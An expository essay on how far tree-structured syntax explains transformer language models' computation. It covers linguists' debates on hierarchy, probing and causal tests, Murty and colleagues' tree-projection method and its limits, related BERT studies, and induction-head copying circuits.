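# How much of a language model's computation is explained by tree-like sentence structure

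## What it would mean for trees to explain a language model

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Linguists describe sentences as trees, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases until one phrase covers the whole sentence. Researchers have looked for such trees inside language models for most of a decade and have often found signs of them. How much of a model's computation has to do with trees is a separate and much less settled question.

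Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) reported in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* that transformers, the neural network design behind current language models, become more tree-like as they train. In a reply on the internet forum LessWrong, a commenter found this plausible but uninteresting. A network trained on tree-structured tasks will probably become tree-like, and most of the training data came from artificial grammars that generate nested structure. Even the one task that used natural sentences, the commenter pointed out, required the network to produce something like a parse tree. The networks were also small, with only two to six layers.

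The commenter then looked at other research, which had traced a few specific behaviours in mid-sized language models, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and had analysed a small network that checks whether brackets balance. The commenter saw no tree in any of these. Because some parts of language modelling are tree-like, the commenter guessed that some tree structure will turn up, perhaps in the earlier layers, but that "it won't explain a large fraction of how the network's internals work". The guess was not based on any measurement. To test it, we need to know what the internals are, what a tree would contribute to them, and what the fraction is a fraction of.

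### Inside a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After every layer it holds one vector per token, the hidden state, and each layer works by adding something to it. If $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, one layer does roughly this:

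$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W h_j, \qquad \text{then} \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i)$$

Attention heads perform the left-hand step, which moves information between positions. Each head has its own matrix $W$, which determines what it copies, and its own weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive, sum to one, and depend on the hidden states. One head might put nearly all its weight on the previous token, while another might put it on the subject of the current verb. The right-hand step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately using a large set of neurons. When researchers count "units" in a model, they may be counting these neurons or the individual coordinates of a hidden state.

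After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most common kind of transformer learns to predict the next word from the words before it (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). BERT, an older model used in much of the research on syntax, instead fills in missing words and can use the words on both sides (so for BERT the sum above runs over all $j$). Both kinds are trained to reduce the prediction loss, which for one token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token. The loss is one bit when $p$ is 1/2 and four bits when $p$ is 1/16. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss.

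Nothing in the transformer's design specifies a tree. An attention head can carry information from any earlier token to any later one, whether or not they are in the same phrase. If a transformer does compute with trees, it learned to do so during training because that lowered the loss.

### Two kinds of tree, and a grammar

Take the sentence "The child ate the red apples". A constituency tree shows its phrases nested inside larger phrases:

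```
               S
          /         \
        NP            VP
       /  \         /    \
     The  child   ate     NP
                       /   |   \
                    the   red   apples
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. Each group under a single label is a constituent, a set of words that acts as one phrase. The usual test is substitution, or whether a single word can replace the group. *What's Surprising About Surprisal* gives the example of "Yesterday I saw my best friend", where "my best friend" is a constituent because "her" can replace it. In the sentence about apples, "them" can replace "the red apples", but no single word can replace "ate the red".

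A dependency tree has no phrase labels. It links each word to the word it depends on:

```
ate
├── child      (subject of "ate")
│   └── The
└── apples     (object of "ate")
    ├── the
    └── red
```

Linguists can convert one kind of tree into the other, but Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) warn in *Schrödinger's Tree* that the conversion is heuristic and loses information. This matters for the experiments because a model may fit one kind of tree better than the other.

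A context-free grammar is a set of rules that generates constituency trees. Every rule rewrites a single symbol as a string of symbols or words. Three rules, plus a list of words, are enough to show the idea:

- S → NP V
- NP → Det N (PP)
- PP → Prep NP

Det stands for a word like "the", N for a noun, V for a verb, Prep for a preposition and PP for a prepositional phrase. Brackets mark an optional part. The rules yield "the keys vanished", "the keys to the cabinet vanished", "the keys to the cabinet in the hall vanished" and so on without limit, because an NP can contain a PP and a PP always contains another NP. In *Structures, Not Strings*, Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues use almost the same noun-phrase rules to argue that a speaker knows something more general than a list of observed patterns. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its symbol regardless of what surrounds it.

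### What a tree settles in an ordinary passage

Consider a model that reads these two sentences and predicts each word in turn:

> The keys to the cabinet were gone when Anna Kowalski told Ruth about the burglary with a sigh. She had let the cat out of the bag by lunchtime, and the police in Paris, the capital of France, wanted to talk to Anna Kowalski.

A tree helps a great deal at "were", because the verb has to agree with "keys", the head of the whole subject phrase, rather than with the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet". Kulmizev and Nivre describe how researchers test models on phrases like this one by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Two sentences that differ only in such a point, one grammatical and one not, are called a minimal pair.

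A tree also helps predict "sigh" in "with a sigh", though less decisively. The phrase attaches to "told", since Anna sighed while telling. If it had attached to "burglary", the word after "with a" might have been "motive" or "twist". But which tree is right depends on what the words mean and on what burglaries and conversations are like, which a grammar doesn't describe.

The tree helps little elsewhere in the passage. "She" could be Anna or Ruth. Syntax rules out some readings of pronouns (in "Ruth admired her", "her" is not Ruth), but here it permits both, and a reader decides by considering who was likely to spill a secret. After "let the cat out of the", the tree has a place for a noun, perhaps with an adjective in front, but thousands of nouns would fit. Predicting "bag" takes familiarity with the idiom. After the second "Anna", the best prediction is "Kowalski" because "Anna Kowalski"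 appeared earlier, and a model can get that right by copying. "France" follows "the capital of" because Paris is the capital of France.

The tree is present and correct in all of these places, but it only narrows the choice to a grammatical category. Something else determines the choice within that category.

### The linguists' own dispute

Some doubts about trees are older than language models and concern human language. One of them is mathematical. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, used subordinate clauses from Swiss German, such as this one, which means "we helped Hans paint the house":

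> mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche
> (we, Hans, the house, helped, paint)

"Hans" is the object of "helped" and must be in the dative case. "The house" is the object of "paint" and must be in the accusative. Lines drawn from each noun to its verb would cross, because the words pair up in the order 1-2-1-2 rather than the 1-2-2-1 order of nested brackets.

Shieber's proof uses Swiss German clauses with $m$ accusative nouns, then $n$ dative nouns, then $m$ verbs that require an accusative, then $n$ verbs that require a dative. Replacing each type of word with a letter gives, apart from some fixed words, strings of the form $a^m b^n c^m d^n$. No context-free grammar generates exactly this set, because such a grammar matches items in nested pairs, like brackets, and here the pairs of $a$ and $c$ cross the pairs of $b$ and $d$. Neither renaming words nor selecting the sentences that fit a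 simple pattern can turn a context-free language into one that is not context-free, so Swiss German is not context-free.

The data came from four native speakers, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on nearly all of them. One objection is that nobody stacks verbs without end, and any limit, even a hundred, would make the language context-free again. Shieber replied that the same reasoning would make every human language finite. That is a fair answer for a theory of grammar, but the objection has more force for a network with a fixed number of layers, trained on text in which people rarely stack more than two or three verbs. The result also rules out only context-free rewriting rules, not dependency trees, which can contain crossing links.

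Frank, Bod and Christiansen (2012) raised a broader challenge in *How Hierarchical is Language Use?*. They accept that hierarchy describes sentences well but doubt that people build much of it when they speak and listen. On their account, a listener may split a sentence into a few consecutive chunks, as in "[Sentences] [can be analysed] [as hierarchically structured]", with no further structure inside or above them. Much of their evidence concerns the distance between words. How often speakers make agreement errors, as in "the coat with the ripped cuffs by the orange balls were", depends much more on how far apart the words are in the string than in the tree. People find the crossed verb order of Dutch easier to understand than the nested order of German. English readers even prefer some sentences that lack one of three required verbs to the correct versions, presumably because they have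 lost track of the early nouns. Frank and colleagues also cite comparisons in which recurrent networks, an older design that reads words strictly in order, predicted human reading times better than models with explicit hierarchy.

A 2026 study by Yngwie Nielsen and Morten Christiansen points the same way. They asked people to decide quickly whether three words could occur together in a sentence. People accepted "wondered if you" faster when they had just seen "knew that she". The two strings have the same sequence of word classes but share no words, and neither is a constituent. Nielsen and Christiansen discuss the study in *Are Trees Real?*, an episode of the podcast Because Language. Nielsen says the experiments cannot show that there are no trees, only that there is more than trees. Christiansen would like to do without trees altogether, but he calls that a hypothesis.

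The case for hierarchy is still strong. "Old men and women" has two readings with the same words in the same order, so word order alone cannot distinguish them. Grammatical rules also seem to depend on structure. "Anybody" is acceptable in "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" but not in "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody", even though "not" comes before it in both. The difference is where the negation sits in the structure. Everaert and colleagues make the same argument with Japanese, where the word for "anything" comes before the negation it depends on, and they hold that the rules of syntax and meaning do not depend on linear order at all.

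Experiments on people also support hierarchy. In *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, participants took "second blue ball" to mean the second of the blue balls, as the nested structure requires, rather than a ball that is both blue and second in the row. In *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, Brennan and Hale (2019) recorded the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook and compared it with three computational models' predictions about each word's part of speech. Hierarchical predictions accounted for some of the brain activity that sequential predictions could not.

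The success of recurrent networks at predicting reading times is also weaker evidence against trees than it seems, because a network that reads words in order may still represent hierarchy internally. Kulmizev and Nivre review early studies in which such networks were sensitive to hierarchy in grammatical agreement. The two camps are also partly answering different questions, since Everaert and colleagues write about what speakers know and Frank and colleagues about what speakers do. A language model is trained on text that people produced, so if people handle much of ordinary language with chunks and familiar sequences, a model can probably predict much of their text the same way.

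### Four meanings of "explain"

When researchers say that trees explain part of a language model, they may mean that they can recover the tree from its hidden states. They test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from hidden states. A probe might output "noun" from the hidden state of "keys", or "subject" from the hidden states of "keys" and "are" together. If the probe does well on sentences it has not seen, the hidden states contain the information. This doesn't show that the model uses it, because hidden states contain a great deal of information that follows from the input words and that the model may never use.

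The claim may instead be causal, meaning that damaging the tree changes the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers disable a component or erase part of the hidden state (an ablation), or push the hidden state in some direction, and observe the output. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) cites a study of Gemma 2B in which such a push switched the predicted verb between singular and plural. An intervention shows that the model relies on what was altered, but not that it needs nothing else. A clumsy intervention can also break unrelated functions, which makes the tree look more important than it is.

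A much more demanding claim is that a tree-structured network could take over the computation. Such a network builds the vector of each phrase from the vectors of its parts and from nothing else:

$$v(\text{ate the red apples}) = g\big(v(\text{ate}),\ v(\text{the red apples})\big)$$

Trees could explain a language model in the sense that the model behaves like a tree-structured network, which processes each phrase without using information from outside it. Murty and colleagues used this sense when they scored how closely a transformer's behaviour can match that of such a network.

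Finally, the claim may be that supplying trees to a model, or building them into its design, lowers its prediction loss. A null result is ambiguous, because trees may be useless for the task or the model may have already learned them from the text.

These tests can give completely different results for the same model, so whether trees "explain" it depends on which test is used. A model could, for example, work out a full parse in its early layers, use it only to choose between "was" and "were", and do everything else by other means. A probe would recover its trees almost perfectly. Erasing the parse would ruin agreement but leave names, idioms and facts unaffected. No tree-structured network could replace the model, and building trees into it would barely change its loss, since it already computes them.

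### A fraction of what?

The LessWrong commenter mentioned a fraction of the internals without naming a unit of measurement. At least four units are possible, and they can give very different numbers for the same model.

One can count the neurons or coordinates that respond to grammar and divide by the total. The result depends on how strong a response must be to count, and a neuron or coordinate that responds to plural subjects may also respond to many other things.

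One measure of how much trees explain is the share of variation in the hidden states across tokens that lies along directions carrying information about the tree. This fits the account in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026), in which language models encode many kinds of linguistic structure together in one high-dimensional space. But a direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. A model could mark plural subjects along one direction out of thousands, with hardly any variance, and still depend on that direction to choose the form of every verb.

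Behaviours could also serve as the denominator, but the share explained would then depend on who chose them. The standard benchmark, BLiMP, has 1,000 English minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns, which linguists chose because they test grammar. A model's BLiMP score is informative about its grammar, but using the benchmark as the denominator leaves out nearly everything else that people use models for.

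Prediction loss covers everything the model was trained to do, so it comes closest to an overall total. A tree might account for only a small share of it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 equally likely tokens, of which 10,000 are nouns. Once a model knows that a noun must follow "let the cat out of the", its loss falls from 15.6 bits to 13.3. Knowing the idiom removes nearly all of the remaining 13.3. Choosing correctly between "was" and "were" lowers the loss by one bit if the model would otherwise guess at random between them, and English verbs show number only some of the time. Real words are far from equally likely, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a model could get every agreement test right even if agreement accounted for very little of its total loss. That small share might also matter more than its size suggests, since readers notice a wrong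 verb at once.

### What the research has counted so far

Very little published work measures a fraction in any of these senses. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025, and extracted 3,074 results. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information. Of 140 "mechanistic" papers, which examine a model's internal workings, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

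Both figures are percentages of papers, so a study counts towards the 85% if its probe found syntax, whether that syntax took up half of the hidden state or a thousandth of it. For the mechanistic papers, the reviewers relied on the strength of evidence that the original authors reported, because the studies, when grouped by method and phenomenon, were too few and too varied to combine. They also note that journals and conferences favour positive findings, which would inflate both figures.

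The review contains a good reason not to use probe results to measure how much a model does with syntax. On BLiMP, models' median accuracy is above 85% in every agreement category, but below 75% for quantifiers and for the rules on which noun a pronoun may refer to, both of which involve meaning as well as grammar. Probes, however, succeed at about the same rate whatever the phenomenon. If a probe's success reflected how much a model does with a piece of syntax, we would expect probe results to vary more like BLiMP accuracies. Graichen and colleagues similarly conclude that successful probing is not in itself a reliable sign that the model uses what the probe finds.

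Interventions could help close that gap, but only 19% of the studies include any. BERT supplies 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together supply 58%. These models fill in blanks, whereas most current models predict the next word. The evidence is also mostly about English, which is the only language in 69% of the papers. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models in the database did fall after a prominent critique of the method in 2022, from 27 that year to 11 the next.

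## Small transformers compared with tree-structured networks

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn some syntax from its own training data that then appears to come from the language model. Murty and colleagues looked for a test that needs neither a probe nor a set of correct parse trees. They started from the fact that a tree-structured network cannot use context from outside the phrase it is processing.

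A tree-structured network gives "red apples" the same vector in "the child ate red apples" as in "red apples are delicious". A transformer's hidden states for these two words can differ between the sentences. If the hidden states contain very little information from outside the phrase, a tree-structured network could have produced similar ones. To test this, researchers can hide the rest of the sentence and measure how much the transformer's vector for the phrase changes.

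### Hiding the context

The measurement takes two runs of the transformer. In the first, the transformer reads the whole sentence $S$ as usual, and the sum of the final hidden states of the words in a phrase $p$ gives the contextual vector $v_p^S$. In the second, an attention mask sets some of the attention weights to zero, so that words inside the phrase cannot take in anything from words outside it. The same sum now gives the context-free vector $\tilde v_p$. The span contextual invariance, or SCI, is the cosine distance between the two:

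$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,p) = 1 - \frac{v_p^S \cdot \tilde v_p}{\lVert v_p^S\rVert \, \lVert \tilde v_p\rVert}$$

It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Despite the name, a low value means that context has little effect on the phrase.

The mask has one adjustable setting, the threshold layer. The mask applies only above this layer, and below it the words attend to the full sentence as usual, so the second vector is completely free of context only if the threshold is zero. Murty and colleagues found that adjusting the threshold often gave much better trees.

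The score of a whole tree is the sum of the distances for every span in it, including the single words. Take the sentence "Children eat apples", with these invented distances:

| Span | Distance |
|---|---|
| Children | 0.10 |
| eat | 0.20 |
| apples | 0.15 |
| Children eat | 0.40 |
| eat apples | 0.10 |
| Children eat apples | 0 |

The whole sentence has a distance of 0 because it has no outside context to hide. Three words allow only two binary trees. The total distance is 0.85 for [[Children eat] apples] and 0.55 for [Children [eat apples]]. The second, which is also the tree a linguist would draw, is the tree projection, the bracketing whose phrases change least when the mask hides their context.

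The tree score is the average total over all possible trees minus the total of the best tree, averaged over the sentences in the dataset $\mathcal D$:

$$t_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{S \in \mathcal D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_T\,\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) - \mathrm{SCI}(S,\widehat T_{\text{proj}})\Big)$$

In the example this is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. The single words and the full sentence appear in both trees and cancel out, so only the choice between "Children eat" and "eat apples" matters.

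Longer sentences have too many possible trees to score one by one (4,862 for ten words), so Murty and colleagues used a greedy search. It tries every place to cut the sentence in two, keeps the cut whose halves have the lowest combined distance, and repeats the procedure inside each half. At every step it also picks a cut at random and adds the difference between the two cuts' combined distances to the score. The score therefore compares the chosen cuts with random cuts inside the recovered tree, which only roughly approximates a comparison with the average over complete random trees.

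Subtracting the average makes sense because an encoder that ignored context entirely would have a distance of 0 for every span, so every possible tree would fit it perfectly. After the subtraction it scores 0, because it favours no tree over any other. But the subtraction also means that the tree score does not measure how well a tree fits. If both two-word spans in the example had distances 0.3 higher, the best tree would fit worse, but the score would still be 0.15. If all the distances doubled, the score would double to 0.30, although every phrase would depend more on its surroundings.

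The greedy procedure also cannot give a score below zero, because the best cut is never worse than a random one. Even meaningless variation in the distances will push the score above zero, so a single tree score means little by itself. The useful evidence comes from comparing scores or checking the recovered trees against something else.

### What the theorem guarantees

So far this is a measure of how much context matters. A theorem connects it to tree-structured networks. Let $f$ be the transformer, $g_\phi$ a tree-structured network with weights $\phi$, and $T$ a choice of one binary tree for each sentence. The error of the tree network is its total distance from the transformer's contextual vectors:

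$$\mathcal L(f,g_\phi,T) = \sum_{S\in\mathcal D}\;\sum_{p\in T(S)} d\big(g_\phi(p),\,v_p^S\big)$$

Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on the error of the best such network:

$$\min_{\phi,T}\,\mathcal L(f,g_\phi,T)\;\le\;\sum_{S\in\mathcal D}\,\min_{T(S)}\,\mathrm{SCI}(S,T(S))$$

The proof starts with a fixed tree for each sentence. A finite set of sentences contains a finite number of phrases, each with one context-free vector, and a large enough tree network can output exactly that vector for each phrase. Its error is then the sum of the SCI distances, so the best tree network for those trees has at most this error. This holds for any choice of trees, including the one with the lowest total, which can be found by minimising the distance for each sentence separately.

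A low SCI total guarantees that a good tree network exists, so nobody has to build or train one to find out. A high total does not rule one out unless the context-free vector of each phrase is also the best single compromise between its vectors in different sentences. In that case, the two sides of the bound are equal. Murty and colleagues checked this condition on random phrases from their three datasets and found that it held approximately on two.

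The "large enough" network in this proof is in effect a lookup table, with a separate entry for every phrase in the data. The proof would also hold for a transformer that gave "red apples" an arbitrary vector unrelated to "red" or "apples", provided that the vector stayed the same in every sentence. If a phrase occurs only once in the data, as most long phrases do, a network of unlimited size can memorise its contextual vector and make no error on it. We therefore learn less from the existence of a close tree-structured approximation than from the low SCI distances themselves.

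The threshold layer also causes a problem, because the proof needs each phrase to have one context-free vector. When the threshold is above zero, the layers below it have already mixed in the rest of the sentence, so the "context-free" vector of "red apples" differs from one sentence to another. Strictly, the theorem covers only encoders with a threshold of zero.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested whether a phrase's vector in a pretrained model follows from its parts by some general rule. Using 823,000 phrases from a collection of hand-parsed English, they tried to predict each phrase's vector in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models from the vectors of its two halves. A weighted sum of the two halves' vectors plus a constant worked best in most cases. For "green eggs and ham" in BERT, this sum was roughly 12 times the vector of "green eggs" plus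 20 times the vector of "and ham", plus the constant.

The raw similarities were very high, but hidden states in these models all point in roughly the same direction, so Liu and Neubig also compared each prediction with the vector of a random phrase. They conclude that the simple composition rule predicts phrases in these pretrained models "with some accuracy". They also asked people how far the meanings of idioms and matched ordinary phrases follow from their parts. The answers mostly did not agree with how predictable the phrases were in the models, so the rule doesn't seem to track meaning closely.

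### Eight encoders on three tasks

The transformers in the 2022 experiments had two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Every word in an encoder can attend to words on both sides. Murty and colleagues trained encoders with two, four and six layers and gave every one of them a decoder of only two layers, so that the encoder would have to do most of the work on the sentence. They used three tasks:

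- COGS pairs sentences generated by a context-free grammar with logical formulas. For "A cookie was blessed", the model has to write a formula stating that there is a cookie and that it is the thing blessed. There are 24,115 training examples.
- M-PCFGSET contains nested instructions for handling lists, such as "copy", "reverse" and "interleave". The model has to carry them out and write the resulting list. It has 65,734 training examples.
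- GeoQuery contains real questions about US geography, such as "Which state has the lowest population density?", which the model has to turn into database queries. It has only 434 training examples.

The six-layer encoder quickly overfitted GeoQuery and failed to generalise, so they left it out. That leaves eight encoders.

The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight, all but the four-layer encoder on GeoQuery. Murty and colleagues then compared the recovered trees with the correct ones using the F1 score, which combines the share of recovered phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the method recovers. A perfect match scores 100. F1 rose during training for every encoder on COGS and M-PCFGSET, but not consistently on GeoQuery.

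They also trained a probe to write out the correct tree from the encoder's hidden states. Its accuracy levelled off early, after about 4,000 training steps on COGS, while the recovered trees kept improving. On M-PCFGSET the recovered trees were better than the probe's, although the probe was trained on correct trees.

An appendix gives a less flattering comparison. For each dataset, it takes the point in training with the best F1 and sets the recovered trees beside three ways of drawing trees that ignore the transformer altogether:

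| Source of trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Always right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Always left-branching | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |

A right-branching tree splits off the first word, then the next, and so on, as in [the [child [ate [red apples]]]]. English phrases tend to grow to the right, so right-branching trees score well even though they ignore what the words are. The tree projections score 0.4 points higher than right-branching trees on COGS but lower on the other two datasets, by more than 20 points on GeoQuery. They score much higher than random trees on the two artificial datasets, so the encoders did learn something about the nesting. The projections improved steadily, "approaching the correct syntax", but ended well short of it.

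Murty and colleagues also tested whether the recovered phrases are real units for the encoder. If they are, a word's final vector should depend more on the other words in its phrase than on words outside it. The researchers added a little random noise to one word's input vector and measured how far another word's vector moved. Using 500 inputs from each dataset, they compared pairs of words in the same recovered phrase with pairs equally far apart in the sentence but in different phrases. In six of the eight encoders, noise had significantly more effect within a phrase than between phrases. With phrases from random trees, the two effects were about the same.

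This is good evidence that the recovered trees describe the encoders and are not just a product of the search. The test is a little circular, because the search picks phrases that depend little on outside words, but adding noise to a word differs from masking it. The test also concerns the recovered phrases, whether or not a linguist would recognise them. Millière counts tree projections as evidence that transformers can learn hierarchical structure, but classes them with probes as correlational. The noise test only partly answers that objection, because it measures changes in the model's hidden states, not in its answers.

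### Tree scores and generalisation

All three datasets have a separate test of compositional generalisation, in which familiar words and structures appear in new combinations. Murty and colleagues trained the four-layer encoder five times on COGS and five times on GeoQuery, saved copies throughout training, and measured each copy's accuracy on the new combinations. On both datasets, this accuracy correlated more strongly with each of the two tree measures, the tree score and the F1 of the recovered trees, than with accuracy on ordinary held-out examples.

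Murty and colleagues left out M-PCFGSET because ordinary accuracy already predicted generalisation perfectly there, so the tree score could not improve the prediction. On COGS, a positive correlation between tree score and generalisation was to be expected, because many of the saved models came from the same training runs, in which most things improve together. The stronger evidence is that the tree measures predicted generalisation better than ordinary accuracy, which also improves over training. Murty and colleagues suggest using the tree score to choose between saved models with similar accuracy, by picking the one that scores highest.

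Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found a similar pattern in small next-word models. They trained models with two to ten layers to turn statements into questions and to change the tense of verbs. The training examples came from artificial grammars and fitted both a rule about word order and a rule about structure. Models of medium depth were the most likely to learn the structural rule and had the highest tree scores. Weight size and attention sparsity did not distinguish these models from the others. The trees recovered from all the models were close to the correct syntax, even for models that failed to generalise, so a model can favour the right trees without applying the right rule. The strength of that preference, which the tree score measures, seems to matter as well.

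### Filling in masked words

All eight encoders learned from examples paired with structured answers. In the most informative experiment for language models, Murty and colleagues removed those answers, hid 15% of the words in the COGS and GeoQuery sentences, and trained five encoders to fill them in, which is how BERT learns. The recovered trees did not move closer to the correct syntax in any of the five. By their count, only two encoders became more tree-like, although they describe a rise in every GeoQuery encoder and in the two-layer COGS encoder, which suggests three.

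They attribute this to the small amount of data and claim only that such training may fail to produce tree-like computation when data are scarce. This is very plausible for GeoQuery, since a network is very unlikely to learn English syntax by filling gaps in 434 questions. It is less convincing for COGS, where the same 24,115 sentences were enough for all three encoders to become more tree-like when trained with the logical formulas. The formulas contain extra information, so training without them may need many more sentences to reach the same point. But the contrast also fits the LessWrong objection that the trees come from tasks that require them, since filling in a masked word takes much less parsing than writing a logical formula.

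Little and Ravoson's *BabyLM Challenge*, a Stanford student project co-advised by Murty, trained a small GPT-2-style model to predict the next word in about 10 million words of ordinary English, mostly subtitles, children's books, dialogue and encyclopaedia articles. The tree score rose during training, with no structured answers in the task. This gives some support to the reply about scarce data, although the task was next-word prediction rather than gap-filling, and the project did not compare the recovered trees with correct ones.

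Little and Ravoson then tried to raise the tree score by adding it to the training objective. With a heavy weight on it, the tree score rose well above that of the ordinary model, but accuracy on BLiMP never got past 54%, compared with 69% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. A model can therefore have a high tree score and still do little better than guessing on a test of grammar. The result does not show that more tree-like models are worse at grammar, because they saved time by cutting sentences to ten words for this part of the training and stopping the runs early.

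### From small encoders to large language models

The 2022 results support the fairly narrow claim that small transformers that learn tasks with nested answers tend to build vectors for some phrases that depend relatively little on the rest of the sentence, and that those that do this more tend to generalise better. Several things besides the type of task and the size of the networks make it hard to extend this claim to large models.

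Correct parses influenced the method. Murty and colleagues describe it as unsupervised, and the search itself never uses a correct tree, but they chose each encoder's threshold layer by how well the resulting trees matched the correct ones. An encoder with two to six layers offers only a few choices, so this selection probably doesn't explain the whole match with syntax. It could have raised the F1 scores by several points, though, and on COGS the projections beat right-branching trees by less than half a point. A model with a hundred layers would offer many more thresholds to choose from.

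Unlike an encoder, a next-word model has no access to later words, so the mask hides nothing from a phrase that starts the sentence, and the phrase's distance is automatically zero. An always left-branching tree consists only of such phrases and single words, so under the current definition it has the lowest possible total, whatever the model has learned. The greedy search may return a different tree because it considers one cut at a time, but then the tree depends on the search procedure as well as on the model.

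A more basic problem is that a model can't predict words well while ignoring context. In "Paris, the capital of France", from the passage about Anna's burglary, a good model must predict "France" at the word "of". Its final hidden state there must therefore contain something about Paris, which lies outside the phrase "the capital of France". A bottom-up tree network computes that phrase the same way whichever city the sentence mentions. Murty and colleagues list pronouns, idioms and ambiguous words as cases that need context. So no tree network of this kind could reproduce everything a good next-word model does. One could only measure how close it comes, which could vary by layer because earlier hidden states may depend less on words outside the phrase than the final ones do.

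The tree score is a difference between two sums of distances, not a measure of that closeness. Both sums depend on sentence length and on how strongly the model uses context in general, so a score of 0.15 does not mean that trees explain 15% of anything. To get a fraction, one could train a tree-structured network to imitate the encoder, put it in the encoder's place, and count how many answers remain correct. The 2022 method is elegant and takes less compute because it avoids training such a network, but as a result nobody knows how well the replacement would have worked.

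As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed the tree score for a large pretrained model. The method needs a separate masked run for every span, or about 200 runs for a 20-word sentence. That would be feasible for a sample of sentences, but Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, considered it too inefficient to use during training. They designed a faster measure of how independent a phrase is of its context. In an ordinary 16-layer model they trained on news text, this measure averaged 0.66 for real phrases and 0.65 for other spans. The small difference is not strong evidence against trees, because the measure uses only the last word of each span and a few attention heads at one layer.

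*Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (Li and Lu, 2023) describes the closest equivalent of the 2022 test for pretrained models, using two sizes each of BERT and its relative RoBERTa. Li and Lu replaced everything on either side of a phrase with a mask token and measured how much the phrase's hidden states changed. They combined this with two other tests borrowed from linguists, which replace the phrase with a single mask token or move it to the start or end of the sentence. They then searched for the tree with the least total change.

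The resulting trees had F1 scores between 46.7 and 49.0 on news text, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees. Leaving out the test that hides the context lowered F1 by two to six points. So models trained only to fill in masked words build phrases that are partly independent of context when trained on far more text than COGS or GeoQuery provides. This is the best support for the reply about scarce data, although an F1 below 50 means the method gets a large share of the phrases wrong.

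The results vary widely by phrase type. In the smaller BERT model, Li and Lu recovered 65% of noun phrases and 74% of prepositional phrases, compared with 25% and 42% for right-branching trees. They recovered only 39% of verb phrases, compared with 72% for right-branching trees. They suggest that noun and prepositional phrases usually mean the same thing whatever surrounds them. If that is right, a tree-structured network might imitate BERT quite well on "the red apples" and much less well on verb phrases such as "ate the red apples", which contain most of a sentence's structure.

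Li and Lu also noticed that long spans change less than short ones because the mask hides less. They corrected for this by comparing each span only with others of the same length. The tree score has no such correction. A lopsided tree contains more long spans than a balanced one, so it can have a lower total for reasons unrelated to syntax.

*StructLens* (2026) uses a different method to build trees from much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It links tokens with similar hidden states and measures how often connected groups of tokens are also next to each other in the text. This tests whether neighbouring words have related vectors, but such a tree can be built from any set of vectors. The method can't show whether a tree-structured network could replace either model, because it doesn't hide the context of a phrase.

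## Copying, name-finding and bracket-checking without a parse tree

The doubt in the LessWrong reply rested on a few mechanisms that researchers worked out in 2021 and 2022, including how language models continue a repeated sequence, how one model picks the right name at the end of a sentence, and how a tiny transformer checks whether brackets balance. Researchers call each mechanism a circuit, a set of connected components that they have shown to carry out a particular behaviour. None of these three circuits builds a parse tree, although the last two tasks seem to need one.

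### Copying with induction heads

In the passage about Anna's burglary, a model can predict the second "Kowalski" by copying the first. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers produce this kind of prediction. If we treat each name as one token, the steps are:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one just before it and copies information about it. The hidden state at "Kowalski" now contains the information that "Anna" came before.
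2. In a later layer, at the second "Anna", an induction head compares the current token with this information at every earlier position. "Kowalski" matches, so the head puts most of its attention there.
3. The induction head copies "Kowalski" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

Step 2 needs the result of step 1, so induction heads occur in models with two layers but not in models with one.

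These steps don't involve phrases. "Anna Kowalski" is a constituent, but after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same heads promote "sat", although "cat" is part of the subject and "sat" is part of the verb phrase. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar.

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. Olsson and colleagues measure this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and argue that induction heads may account for most of it. Experiments that disable the heads support this claim directly in small models, but the evidence in large models is correlational. The claim covers only the improvement within a text, not the whole loss.

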